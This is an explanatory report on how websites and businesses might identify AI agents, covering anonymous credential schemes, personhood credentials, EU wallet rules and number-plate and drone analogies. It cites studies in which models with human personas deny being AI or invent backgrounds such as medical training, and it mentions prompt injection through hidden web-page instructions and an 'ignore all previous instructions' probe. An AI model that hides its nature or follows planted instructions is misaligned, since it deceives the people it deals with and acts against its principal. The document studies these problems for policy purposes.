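Rescorla and Barnes describe the proposal as an early draft that has not yet had significant security analysis, and it expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it. The July version takes its cryptography from MoLE, the architecture of Schlesinger and colleagues. In *MoLE Protocols*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) compute the nullifier from the endorsement's secret and the time period, without the site's name. An agent that used one endorsement at both the theatre and the restaurant would show them the same nullifier, so the two businesses could link the visits. Rescorla and Barnes have noted that this may prevent an agent from reusing an endorsement at all,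 and reuse makes their system practical for an agent that visits many sites.

### PACT and the case against trusted devices

MoLE grew out of a larger project, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which covers people's browsers as well as agents. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* names Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify as PACT's backers. They announced the project in June 2026.

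Mozilla observes that bots do harm by operating at a scale no person could match. A site therefore needs to know only that a visitor is staying within a limit, not who the visitor is. The limit works only if it depends on something scarce, because an attacker who can freely get new credentials can keep restarting the count.

Technology companies have already proposed relying on one scarce thing, the device. In *device attestation*, hardware built into a phone or computer proves to a website what software is running on it. Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023, would have verified the browser, the operating system and the device. Mozilla objects that sites could then have admitted only approved browsers, making it almost impossible to launch a new one.

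With Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, an Apple device receives a limited batch of tokens that sites can't link. Mozilla praises that part of the design, but objects that users need expensive hardware that stays under the manufacturer's control. The design also protects privacy only if the party that vouches for the user and the party that issues the tokens don't collude. Apple can choose partners it trusts, but an open system in which anyone could play either role can't rule out collusion. An agent that runs in a data centre also has no phone of its own to vouch for it.

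PACT would accept other scarce things, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an old account in good standing. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* gives the example of a VPN, a service that routes many customers' traffic through shared addresses. Sites often block these addresses because a few customers misbehave. If the VPN company vouched for each subscriber, a site could limit individual subscribers and let the rest through.

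An agent using PACT could carry its user's credential, in which case the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Schlesinger and colleagues note that a site can't tell from the credential alone whether the agent or the user is at work. Ruth's agent would therefore avoid the refusals that many sites give to declared AI agents, but the credential couldn't serve as notice that the visitor is an AI or as proof that a human is present. Alternatively, the agent's operator could act as an issuer and vouch for its own agents, and each site would decide whether to accept that operator.

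In Rescorla and Barnes's system, the theatre normally knows which issuer vouched for a visitor, but under PACT it would learn only that one of the issuers it trusts did so. The issuer's name can be revealing, for example if the issuer is a clinic or a dating site where the visitor has an account. However, under PACT every newcomer has to start with the same allowance, which in practice means one low enough for the weakest issuer on the list. Visitors who behave well can then earn more.

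Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not yet live at the end of July 2026. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss MoLE, a step that comes before any decision to form a working group.

### Cheap, borrowed and hidden credentials

Rescorla and Barnes concede that if registration is cheap and the checks are weak, one bot can obtain many credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate a malicious user's total access as *X × E*, where *X* is the number of requests the user can make before a site cuts off a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements the user holds. A reseller with 400 endorsements and a limit of 100 requests per credential can make 40,000 requests.

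Charging for endorsements can burden honest buyers without deterring resellers. At $100 each, the reseller's 400 endorsements would cost $40,000, but the reseller would still profit if each basket earned $150 and the endorsements worked for the next show too. Ruth would pay the extra $100 for one evening out. Mozilla proposes relying instead on things that honest people already have, such as a bank account, because it is hard to get 400 accounts in different names. Issuers must also limit how many endorsements they give each customer, and a site can drop an issuer that doesn't.

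The theatre would also have to choose carefully what it counts. Filling a basket may take only ten page requests, so a limit of 100 requests an hour would let each credential fill ten baskets. With ACT, the theatre could deduct one credit for a page and 90 for a basket, so an allowance of 100 credits would cover only one purchase.

Lending is harder to prevent. Rescorla and Barnes point out that two clients who use different sites can collude to exceed their limits. If Ruth never goes to football matches and a neighbour never goes to the theatre, each can lend the other an unused allowance. The PACT proposal, as quoted in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass*, a discussion on a privacy forum, relies on rate limits to prevent such sharing. A lender uses up an allowance and may lose it if the borrower misbehaves. ACT makes lending somewhat harder, because each request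 replaces the credential and two people can't spend from it at the same moment. These measures wouldn't deter someone who never goes to the theatre and would happily rent out that allowance for five euros.

Losing visible patterns may matter more to sites. In *credential stuffing*, an attacker tries stolen passwords on one account after another. A site that can link the attempts can tell that one visitor has failed to log in to fifty accounts. With unlinkable credentials, the same attempts look like fifty visitors who each mistyped a password. Rescorla and Barnes reply that sites can still use older clues, such as network addresses. Those clues are weak for agents, because thousands of users may share one platform's addresses.

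ACT handles this better. The theatre could deduct 20 credits for every failed login, so an agent with 100 credits would be locked out after five, without the theatre ever knowing that the attempts were connected. Cloudflare calls this a rudimentary defence, since the theatre still has to judge each request as it arrives, and some attacks look suspicious only when many requests are viewed together.

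Rescorla and Barnes leave it to issuers to assess bots, but an issuer doesn't see how its customers behave at the theatre, and the theatre can't name the customer it wants to complain about. Mozilla hopes to solve part of this problem with encrypted reports. A group of servers would add up the reports, so that a site learns what share of abuse came through each issuer but nothing about individuals. The site could then drop a careless issuer, although that issuer's honest customers would lose access too. The July draft of the MoLE architecture still has only a one-sentence note of work to be done in its section on this feedback.

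### Who gets to issue credentials?

A blog post on rud.is (2026) accepts that PACT's cryptography is sound but criticises its governance. It argues that whoever may issue tokens will hold the power, and that nobody has settled who that will be. It predicts that tokens will begin as an optional convenience, and that each site will tighten its rules a little until visitors can't do without one. Archives, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers would suffer first, because no issuer knows them.

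Cloudflare acknowledges the danger in similar terms: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A token that now shows that someone solved a puzzle could later show that they own a recent phone or have a Google account. Cloudflare argues that websites are already restricting access by demanding logins and blocking shared IP addresses, and that they will require visitors to identify themselves if anonymous proofs are not available.

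The designers have built in several safeguards. Each site chooses who checks its visitors, and each checker chooses which issuers to trust, so a new issuer doesn't need a dominant company's permission. Schlesinger and colleagues also want browsers and agents to ignore some optional requests for a credential at random, even when they hold one. Sites would then keep seeing legitimate visitors who don't present credentials, and would have to keep serving them. This directly counters the ratchet, but only while credentials remain optional.

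If no issuer will vouch for a visitor, the visitor could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, which Mozilla presents as no worse than today. But Mozilla also observes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. A site that agrees has little reason to keep offering CAPTCHAs as an alternative.

Several incentives still favour a small number of issuers. Agents need credentials that work almost everywhere, so Rescorla and Barnes consider it simplest to have only a few issuers, or at least only a few policies. Large issuers also offer larger anonymity sets. Hiding the issuer's name lets small issuers share one large set, but Mozilla admits that hiding it makes a bad issuer harder to spot, which may lead sites to trust only familiar names. Companies that check visitors also benefit from size, because larger ones see more behaviour and can apply one limit across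 more sites. Cloudflare and Akamai, which already filter traffic for many websites, would start with a large advantage.

Cloudflare argues that a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. It says no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable. Cloudflare insists that the open web be decentralised, but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to combine this with anonymity and accountability. As a test, it proposes that engineers stop if people anywhere can no longer build their own device or browser, choose any operating system and still reach the web. For a student who writes an agent at home, a system would pass that test only if an issuer the theatre trusts agreed to vouch for her, or if the theatre still sold tickets to visitors without a credential.

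## Who may demand identification, and what if nobody asks?

An anonymous credential protects Ruth only if something prompts her agent to present it. The theatre's server can challenge every visitor automatically, but the restaurant's receptionist has to suspect that the caller is an AI, decide to ask, and then judge whether the answer is true.

### How often people notice an AI

For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 503 British adults and found that 62.6 per cent had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service. A survey like this misses every conversation in which the AI raised no doubt, so experiments better show how often people are fooled.

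UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a Turing test with nearly 500 participants. Each judge texted with a person and a model at the same time, usually for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it over the person 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges.

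Those judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI, but a receptionist gets no such warning. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 people that they would chat with two strangers for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of those who did decided that their partner was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. At the end of the week, 46 per cent installed an app that the AI recommended, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mostly to hindsight, but it also suggests that people can overlook clues when they have no reason to look for them. *Blissful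 (A)Ignorance* (2025) likewise found that readers who had heard nothing about AI judged the sender of a written message just as they would have if they had known that a human wrote it.

Other studies found that people usually do notice when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 per cent of participants who chatted with an unlabelled chatbot said they had been talking to one. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), which used video calls, 80.5 per cent said they had recognised the AI within ten seconds, and only 1 per cent never did. But these participants had signed up for research and answered only afterwards, and the video study revealed the AI by asking how long they had taken to recognise it.

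The evidence for telephone calls is mixed. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to recorded conversations and say whether one of the speakers was a machine. The nine speech systems passed as human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, while real people passed 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. What the systems said made sense, but their rhythm and emotion gave them away. These listeners also knew to listen for a machine, and the results only run to September 2025.

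*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on short clips of scam calls, with "ums" written into the script. They were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, though the sample is tiny and a clip is easier to fake than a conversation. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) reports an ordinary call in which a Brisbane radio host talked to "Daniel", who was selling property, for several minutes before realising that Daniel was an AI. Ruth's agent needs less than a minute to book a table, so the person who answers may not have time to notice that the caller is an AI.

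Even suspicious people may not ask whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* gave 784 people in 49 countries a conversation with a partner who might be human or AI, and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31 per cent asked directly. Others asked a personal question, such as whether the partner was married, or proposed a video call, and 3 per cent tried a trick such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. The largest group, 37 per cent, asked no probing question. People asked directly least often in scenarios built around deception. On a dating site, for example, the question could insult a genuine match.

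### Why a spoken answer proves little

Asking "Are you a robot?" may not get the receptionist a straight answer. *RealityTest* put direct questions like this to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. None of the roles included an instruction to hide being an AI. The text models said they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, so the receptionist might get a different answer by rephrasing it.

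The researchers then took the best performers and added one sentence to their instructions, "Never say you are AI." Disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. *Disclosure By Design*, an earlier study from the same institute, had tried the opposite instruction, telling the model always to disclose when asked. When a second instruction told it to hide its identity, it disclosed that it was AI less than 25 per cent of the time. Gressel and colleagues gave the persona from their chat experiment to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one a hundred times, in five wordings, whether it was an AI. The models did not admit it in any of the 300 replies.

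A model can also mislead people about being an AI without being told to. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) assigned professions to 16 open-weight models and asked where their expertise came from. The models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of their answers when given neutral instructions, but in 36.2 per cent when assigned the role of neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or shop owner. As neurosurgeons, they disclosed it in only 3.8 per cent of answers to the first question about their expertise, and some answers described medical school and years of surgery.

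Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so these figures show how rarely a model says it is an AI without being asked directly. They matter for agents because a provider may well give an agent the persona of a personal assistant, with a name and a friendly manner. If the receptionist asks how long the agent has worked for Ruth, it may invent a number of years.

When Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's role, disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent. Providers can also train a model to disclose even when instructed not to, as *Disclosure By Design* recommends, and the EU's duty to answer truthfully gives them a legal reason to do so. *Disclosure By Design* also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself, but rejected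 it because many people would never learn the phrase and attackers would know which input to train the model to ignore.

"Yes, I'm an AI" is fairly good evidence, since few callers gain anything by saying so falsely, but "No" is very weak evidence even when it is true. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 chats on an Indian crisis helpline staffed by human counsellors. Clients suspected an AI in 0.8 per cent of chats in June 2024 and 2.6 per cent in March 2025. Counsellors usually reassured these clients, and 54.8 per cent of those reassured became less suspicious. One counsellor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!", which an AI with a human persona could also have typed.

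### Who is entitled to ask

Checking an agent's credential is more reliable than asking the agent whom it represents, but it is also more intrusive. If any website can demand this information, many will ask for more than they need, and some will be set up only to collect it.

The EU faced this problem with its Digital Identity Wallet, the app for official proofs, and its solution is to identify the party that asks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out the rules, which apply from 24 December 2026. If the theatre wanted to check customers' wallets, it would go through these steps:

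1. **Registration.** The theatre tells a national register who it is and which data it intends to request for which purpose. The register is public, and both people and software can read it, as GÉANT, the organisation behind Europe's research networks, explains.
2. **Certificate.** The theatre receives an access certificate, which proves its identity to any wallet.
3. **Request.** When the theatre asks for data, the wallet checks the certificate. It can also compare the request with the use that the theatre registered. APTITUDE Consortium's *Implementation Profiles for the Trust Framework* notes that this use always appears in the signed register, while a second certificate that states it is optional.
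4. **Answer.** The customer decides whether to share the data.

The regulation's ninth recital (reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law) restates the main limit, that a relying party may not ask for anything beyond what it registered. It adds that users should be able to check the registration. The European Commission also included rules for suspending and cancelling registrations, so a theatre that asked for too much could lose its access. But registration does not guarantee restraint, because a business can register a broad purpose and customers may approve whatever appears on the screen.

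No comparable register seems to exist for those who demand identification from AI agents. It would need to start by requiring checkers to prove that they are entitled to ask, and the amount of proof should depend on how much the answer reveals. Anyone who deals with an agent should be able to ask whether it is an AI, because the answer exposes nobody, and a small restaurant should not have to register to ask. But if the theatre demands Ruth's name, it should have to show a certificate that allows it to do so.

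The agent's signed answer should also name the site that asked. Otherwise a fake ticket shop could start a purchase at the real theatre, receive the theatre's random number, and present that number to Ruth's agent as its own. The agent would sign it, and the fake shop could use the signature to pose as Ruth's agent at the theatre. If the signed text contains the fake shop's web address, the theatre will reject it.

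The answer should disclose no more than the question requires. For a purchase of 120 euros, the theatre needs to know only that the agent may spend that amount, so the answer can be "yes" without revealing that the limit is 200. Ordinary software should enforce this, not the language model. Hidden instructions on a web page may persuade a model that the theatre needs Ruth's date of birth, but they can't change the output of a program that releases only what the certificate permits.

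Ruth also needs a record of who asked, what they wanted to know and what they learned. It is safest in her own wallet, because a central record would show where her agent shops. But then the authorities would have to rely on complaints from people like Ruth to learn which websites ask for too much.

The rules also need to cover refusal, because the right to refuse means little if the theatre can turn away any agent that withholds its principal's name. They could let the theatre deny only what depends on the answer, so that an anonymous agent could look at the seating plan but could not reserve seats on credit. A refusal should also look the same whether the agent lacks a credential or chooses not to show it, so that the theatre can't work out which credentials Ruth holds.

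### When an agent shows nothing

All of this assumes that the agent responds to a challenge. An agent that works inside Ruth's own browser, or whose maker built it to imitate a person, may give the theatre nothing to check and no sign that an agent is involved.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers by a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, says that when an agent offers evidence, the service should check who runs it, what its principal allowed, and whether the request stays within those limits. When the agent offers none, the service should control the action instead of the visitor, with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A diagram in the briefing includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which could work at an entrance reserved for agents, but Loosemore accepts that many agents will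 use the same entrance as everyone else.

With limits chosen for illustration, Ruth's ticket purchase could go either way:

| Stage | The agent shows evidence | The agent shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The server checks the provider's signature | The server registers an ordinary browser |
| Authority | The bank's credential allows two tickets, up to 200 euros, until Friday at six | Ruth's login shows only that somebody controls her account |
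| Cap | The credential's limits, and the theatre's own | Four seats per account and payment card |
| Confirmation | Only for an unusual order | Ruth approves the seats and the price on her phone |
| Afterwards | A receipt, with the credential on file | A receipt, and an hour in which to cancel |

Loosemore advises treating a valid login session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button. A theatre that follows this advice no longer has to detect agents. The ticket cap applies equally to Ruth, her agent and a reseller, who would need a hundred accounts and a hundred cards to buy four hundred seats.

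The confirmation also protects Ruth when a hidden instruction has steered her agent towards the 190-euro seats, but only if the confirmation request reaches her through a channel the agent doesn't control. A hijacked agent that can read her email would probably click a confirmation link itself.

If anyone can cancel a theatre booking within an hour, a reseller can hold good seats for that hour for free, offer them elsewhere and return the ones that don't sell. The theatre could charge a small cancellation fee, or stop offering cancellation to accounts that use it often. Restaurants can use simpler versions of these tools, such as a text message that the customer must answer and a deposit for large groups.

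These controls burden everyone, because the theatre can't limit them to agents it hasn't recognised. Even a person typing in their own order for two tickets has to reach for a phone. The extra step gives providers a reason to have their agents identify themselves, as long as the theatre lets verified agents skip it. But if verified agents are refused more than anonymous ones, as declared agents often are now, providers have a reason to keep their agents anonymous.

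Card payments already have caps, receipts and refunds, but Loosemore says he doesn't know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health care or housing. It also does little to limit volume. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 per cent after a commercial AI platform began filing them. People had authorised those objections, so a check of authority would have let them through, and the municipality could hardly cap a taxpayer's right to object.

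### Asking people to prove that they are people

If agents can stay silent, a relying party could instead ask humans to prove that they are human. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which let users show "that they are real people—not AIs—to online services" without disclosing personal information (quoted in *Personhood Credentials*, 2025). An issuer checks that an applicant is a person who has not already enrolled, so each person gets at most one credential. The holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are.

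The limit of one credential per person would interest the theatre because it could apply its cap of four seats to each credential. The reseller would then need a hundred people instead of a hundred accounts to buy four hundred seats. However, the limit holds only within a single issuer. If the theatre accepted five issuers, one person could hold five credentials.

Nobody has yet deployed the full design, according to *Clear Human Web* (2026), which compared the options in November 2026. The systems in use each provide a part of it:

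- Apple's device tokens show that a genuine device is present, not a person.
- Biometric schemes, of which World ID is the best known, scan the iris to establish that someone has not enrolled before. The person can then give each website a proof that other sites can't link to theirs. Everyone has to enrol through one private operator, with a part of the body that they can't replace if the data leaks.
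- Idena, a blockchain, has its participants take a kind of Turing test, according to *Personhood Credentials*. That looks less secure now that models pass such tests.

*Clear Human Web* proposes a single registered issuer between a person's wallet and the websites. The websites would receive only tokens with a blind signature.

With a personhood credential, the receptionist still could not tell whether a human or an AI was on the line. Ruth could let her agent use her credential, and the proof would be valid, because it shows only that a real person holds it. That is enough to ration tickets but not to establish that a human is speaking. People could also rent out their credentials, as they could the anonymous allowances that sites may one day issue.

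The main objection is that the burden moves to people who have done nothing new. Companies and their customers gain from sending agents, while everybody else has to enrol somewhere and keep proving they are human, which used to be taken for granted. The counsellors on the Indian helpline already spend part of a crisis conversation doing this. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners, who recognised genuine voices 64.1 per cent of the time, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021. Listeners had become more suspicious of real people, but their accuracy on fake voices had not changed.

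Supporters can reply that this suspicion is the reason to have credentials, which would settle it in a second, and that honest people have a motive to show one, whereas a deceptive operator will never mark its agents. But a missing credential is informative only when almost everyone has one. Suppose a business receives 1,000 calls, 900 from people and 100 from agents that hide what they are, and no agent has borrowed a credential. If 60 per cent of the people hold credentials, the calls without one come from 360 people and 100 agents, so the business can't reasonably hang up on them. If 99 per cent do, the calls without one come from nine people and 100 agents, and hanging up starts to look sensible. The nine might include someone without accepted identity papers, someone who refused an iris scan, and someone calling from a borrowed phone.

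## What do number plates, driving licences and drone broadcasts show?

Britain has required number plates since 1904, and vehicle identification there and elsewhere now combines a permanent mark with checks on demand. Because nearly every car carries a plate, a car without one stands out and gives the police a reason to stop it. An agent without a credential doesn't stand out on the web, because most visitors don't present one.

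### Four identifiers for one car

Suppose Ruth drives to the theatre. Anyone she passes can read her number plate, which is a pseudonym for the car. A government registry connects the plate to a name and address, but only some people may search it. Her driving licence is a credential she shows if the police stop her. The manufacturer has also stamped a 17-character chassis number into the car, so an inspector can check that the plate belongs to that car.

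| Identifier | Who can read it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate | Anyone in sight, at any time | A pseudonym for the car |
| Registry entry | Police, local authorities and others with an accepted reason | The name and address of the car's keeper |
| Driving licence | An officer who stops the car, or a business the driver shows it to | Who is driving, and whether they may |
| Chassis number | Someone who inspects the car | Which physical car this is |

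Britain keeps separate registers of vehicles and drivers, because a number plate can't show who is driving and a licence can't show whose car it is. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency describes both registers in a leaflet (DVLA, 2022). The vehicle register holds the keeper's name and address. The driver register also holds photographs, convictions and medical information, so the agency releases less from it. For example, a car-hire company can check a customer's entitlement to drive only if the customer authorises it.

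The law also treats reading a plate differently from asking for a licence. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police may not stop a car at random to check the driver's licence and registration, and must have a reasonable suspicion that something is wrong. British law, by contrast, lets a uniformed officer stop any driver. In both countries, an officer can read a plate without a reason, because that doesn't require stopping anyone. The permanent mark therefore has less legal protection than the credential, which mattered little when people had to write plates down by hand at the roadside.

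### The registry behind the plate

A plate protects Ruth's privacy only as well as the registry does. In Britain, private companies and individuals can obtain a keeper's details without the keeper's consent if they show "reasonable cause", which generally means an incident for which the driver or keeper may be liable.

Suppose Ruth's car overstays in a private car park, where a camera has recorded its plate. The operator asks the agency who the car's keeper was on that date and pays £2.50 for the answer. The operator must belong to an accredited trade association, use the data only for the purpose it gave, and keep the data confidential. Obtaining the details under false pretences is an offence. An operator with an electronic link to the register must also pass a six-month probation and accept audits.

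The operator now knows who keeps the car, but Ruth's brother may have been driving. Before October 2012, a keeper didn't have to name the driver or accept liability. A law for England and Wales now lets the operator pursue the keeper for the unpaid charge if the operator meets certain conditions, such as issuing the notice within 14 days when it relies on cameras. Tracing a pseudonym to a name is of limited use until the law also establishes what the named person owes.

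These safeguards check the purpose of each request but do not limit how many are made. *Private parking companies issue a record 14.4m tickets to drivers*, from the RAC, a British motoring organisation, reports that parking companies made 14.4 million requests in the year to March 2025, more than twice as many as six years earlier. At £2.50 each, the requests would have cost about £36 million, while the charges they supported were worth up to £1.4 billion. The fee probably does little to discourage requests, because it is a fortieth of the £100 that each one may bring in.

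Checks on the companies have been imperfect too. RAC's *Government audit identifies issues with more than half of private parking firms* concerns how those firms used the agency's data. In October 2026 the British government put a new code of practice before Parliament. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *PM puts the brakes on rip-off parking charges and car scams* (2026), operators that break the code risk losing access to the register. This is a serious threat because operators need the register to find out whom to bill.

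American registries were once far more open. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home after getting her address through a private investigator who used California's motor vehicle records. Congress responded in 1994 with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which forbids state motor vehicle departments to disclose personal information from their records except for listed purposes. People can sue anyone who unlawfully obtains or uses their information, as EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* explains, and the Act sets minimum damages of $2,500.

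Congress later tightened the Act. Under the text on the State of Maryland's *Federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* page, states generally can't release photographs, social security numbers or medical information without the person's express consent. States also need permission before they sell records to marketers.

South Carolina challenged the Act as an intrusion on the states and lost in the Supreme Court in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reported the Court's reasoning that the Act regulates states as "owners of databases" and doesn't make them regulate their citizens. In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), according to EPIC, the Court ruled that lawyers can't use the records to find clients.

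The Act still has many exceptions, including for courts, insurers and employers of commercial drivers. Licensed private investigators are also exempt if they are acting for one of the other permitted purposes. A stalker today would need an investigator who was willing to lie about the purpose or who didn't ask about it. The Act made abuse riskier and gave victims a remedy, but people entitled to search the registry can still misuse it.

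### From glances to journeys

All of these rules govern how a plate is linked to a name. An automatic plate reader can do harm even if nobody looks up the name. It photographs each passing car, converts the plate to text, and stores the text with the time and place. Anyone who can search the database can then find out where a car has been. If the car appears near the same house every evening and the same clinic every Tuesday, the searcher may be able to work out whose it is without the registry.

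In the United States the argument centres on Flock Safety, which supplies cameras to police forces and private communities. Even DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras, accepts the company's approximate count. Its *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) puts the number in service at 123,638. The monthly total in the group's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026) works out at roughly 5,400 scans per camera per day. British police cameras read plates at a similar rate. RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* reports about 90 million reads a day from more than 18,000 cameras, or about 5,000 each.

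US courts have had to decide whether police need a warrant to search this history. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that a driver on a public road can't expect the car to go unnoticed. Most judges have extended that reasoning to plate readers, because the cameras don't follow a car minute by minute.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, departed from that pattern and threw out plate-reader evidence in a drug case. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that a deputy searched the database for a car on the highway "for no apparent reason other than" its Californian plate. The search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings across several states. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling*, reports that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, a June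 2026 Supreme Court decision that limits police searches of location histories held by technology companies.

In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to follow Hill's ruling. He considered each sighting a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road, and wrote that a court must rule on what the system does now, not on what it may become. Neither ruling binds the other court, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling.

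Lewis is right that one sighting reveals little, but the deputy got fifty sightings from a single query. A plate's privacy depended on the effort of collecting sightings, which the cameras have removed. The stronger argument for the searches is that they work. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders cite studies in which plate readers reduced car theft and helped to solve other crimes. But he also points to many reports of officers who used the systems to stalk women. These officers were authorised users, so a rule that only the police may search would not have stopped them.

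A search can also go far beyond what the people who approved the cameras intended. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who it said had induced her own abortion. These included cameras in states where abortion is legal, among them one that a town in Illinois had put up to catch car thieves. The sheriff said that the woman's family feared for her life and that the office only wanted to get her to a hospital.

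Opposition has grown quickly. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some have only changed supplier and that privacy experts consider the alternatives no better. Lawyers who reviewed Flock's contracts told Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, that the contracts don't clearly define who owns the records.

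Web servers already work like plate readers, because they routinely log the requests they receive. Restricting access to the principal's name in a registry would protect Ruth from a lookup, but a fixed identifier would still leave a history in those logs. Companies that filter traffic for thousands of websites could most easily compile that history.

### Cloned, ghost and missing plates

Like an unsigned user-agent string, a number plate is easy to forge, because it is only a number on a piece of plastic. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* distinguishes cloned plates, which copy another car's registration, from ghost plates, which people can read but cameras can't, usually because of a transparent film.

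Reports of cloned number plates rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,394 in 2025, and reports of stolen plates rose from 3,376 to 7,381. The insurer Direct Line Group obtained these figures from the DVLA and published them in *Sharp rise in stolen and cloned plates* (2026). The cloning figures include cases in which a camera may have misread a plate, and they leave out clones that nobody has noticed. Drivers usually discover that their plate has been cloned when they receive somebody else's fine, so a criminal who copies a plate and drives carefully may never appear in the count.

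Drivers seem to hide their own number plates much more often than they copy someone else's. Britain has roughly 42 million licensed vehicles, and there was about one report of cloning for every 3,700 of them in 2025. The parliamentary inquiry that RAC describes estimated that up to one vehicle in fifteen has a modified plate that breaks the rules. Some of those owners may only like the look of raised lettering, but even if nine in ten do, plates modified to avoid identification would outnumber reported clones by about 25 to one.

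People are most likely to evade identification when being identified costs them money. In about 1,000 checks with cameras that can detect ghost plates, Transport for London found non-compliant plates on 41 per cent of licensed taxis, whose drivers can use them to avoid drop-off and road charges. Later checks on around 800 vehicles found 38 per cent. With samples of this size, the fall could easily be due to chance, although the inquiry took it as a sign that enforcement was working.

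The supply chain is weak as well. Britain has 34,455 registered plate suppliers. Many work from homes or small workshops, nobody checks their backgrounds, and some who handle customers' identity documents have convictions for fraud or violence. The inquiry recommends fewer suppliers, annual fees, audits and security features in the plates. In credential terms, the suppliers issue the visible token, and they can be careless even when the register is accurate.

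A digital signature would prevent the simplest kind of cloning, because copying the visible number would no longer be enough, but it would not stop ghost plates. Signatures have the same limit on the web, where an agent can avoid them by posing as an ordinary browser.

### Drones that broadcast the pilot's position

A number painted on a drone would be unreadable from the ground, and the person flying it may be out of sight. In January 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule called Remote ID that addresses both problems by radio. It covers drones that must be registered, which excludes recreational drones under 250 grams.

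The drone broadcasts a message about once a second from take-off to shutdown, and a nearby phone with a suitable app can receive it. The message contains an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. If Remote ID is built in, the message also contains the position of the control station, which is normally in the operator's hands. An older drone with an add-on module broadcasts its take-off point instead. Operators can fly drones without Remote ID at sites the FAA has approved for this.

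The identifier is either the drone's serial number or a *session ID*, a temporary code for one flight. The FAA shares registration details with the police and security agencies but not with the public, so bystanders can't look up the name behind either identifier. An observer can still use a serial number to recognise the same drone on a later flight, which a new session ID for each flight would prevent. Add-on modules can't use session IDs. The FAA also left the procedure for issuing them to a later policy, so the rule allowed this more private option before operators had a practical way to use it.

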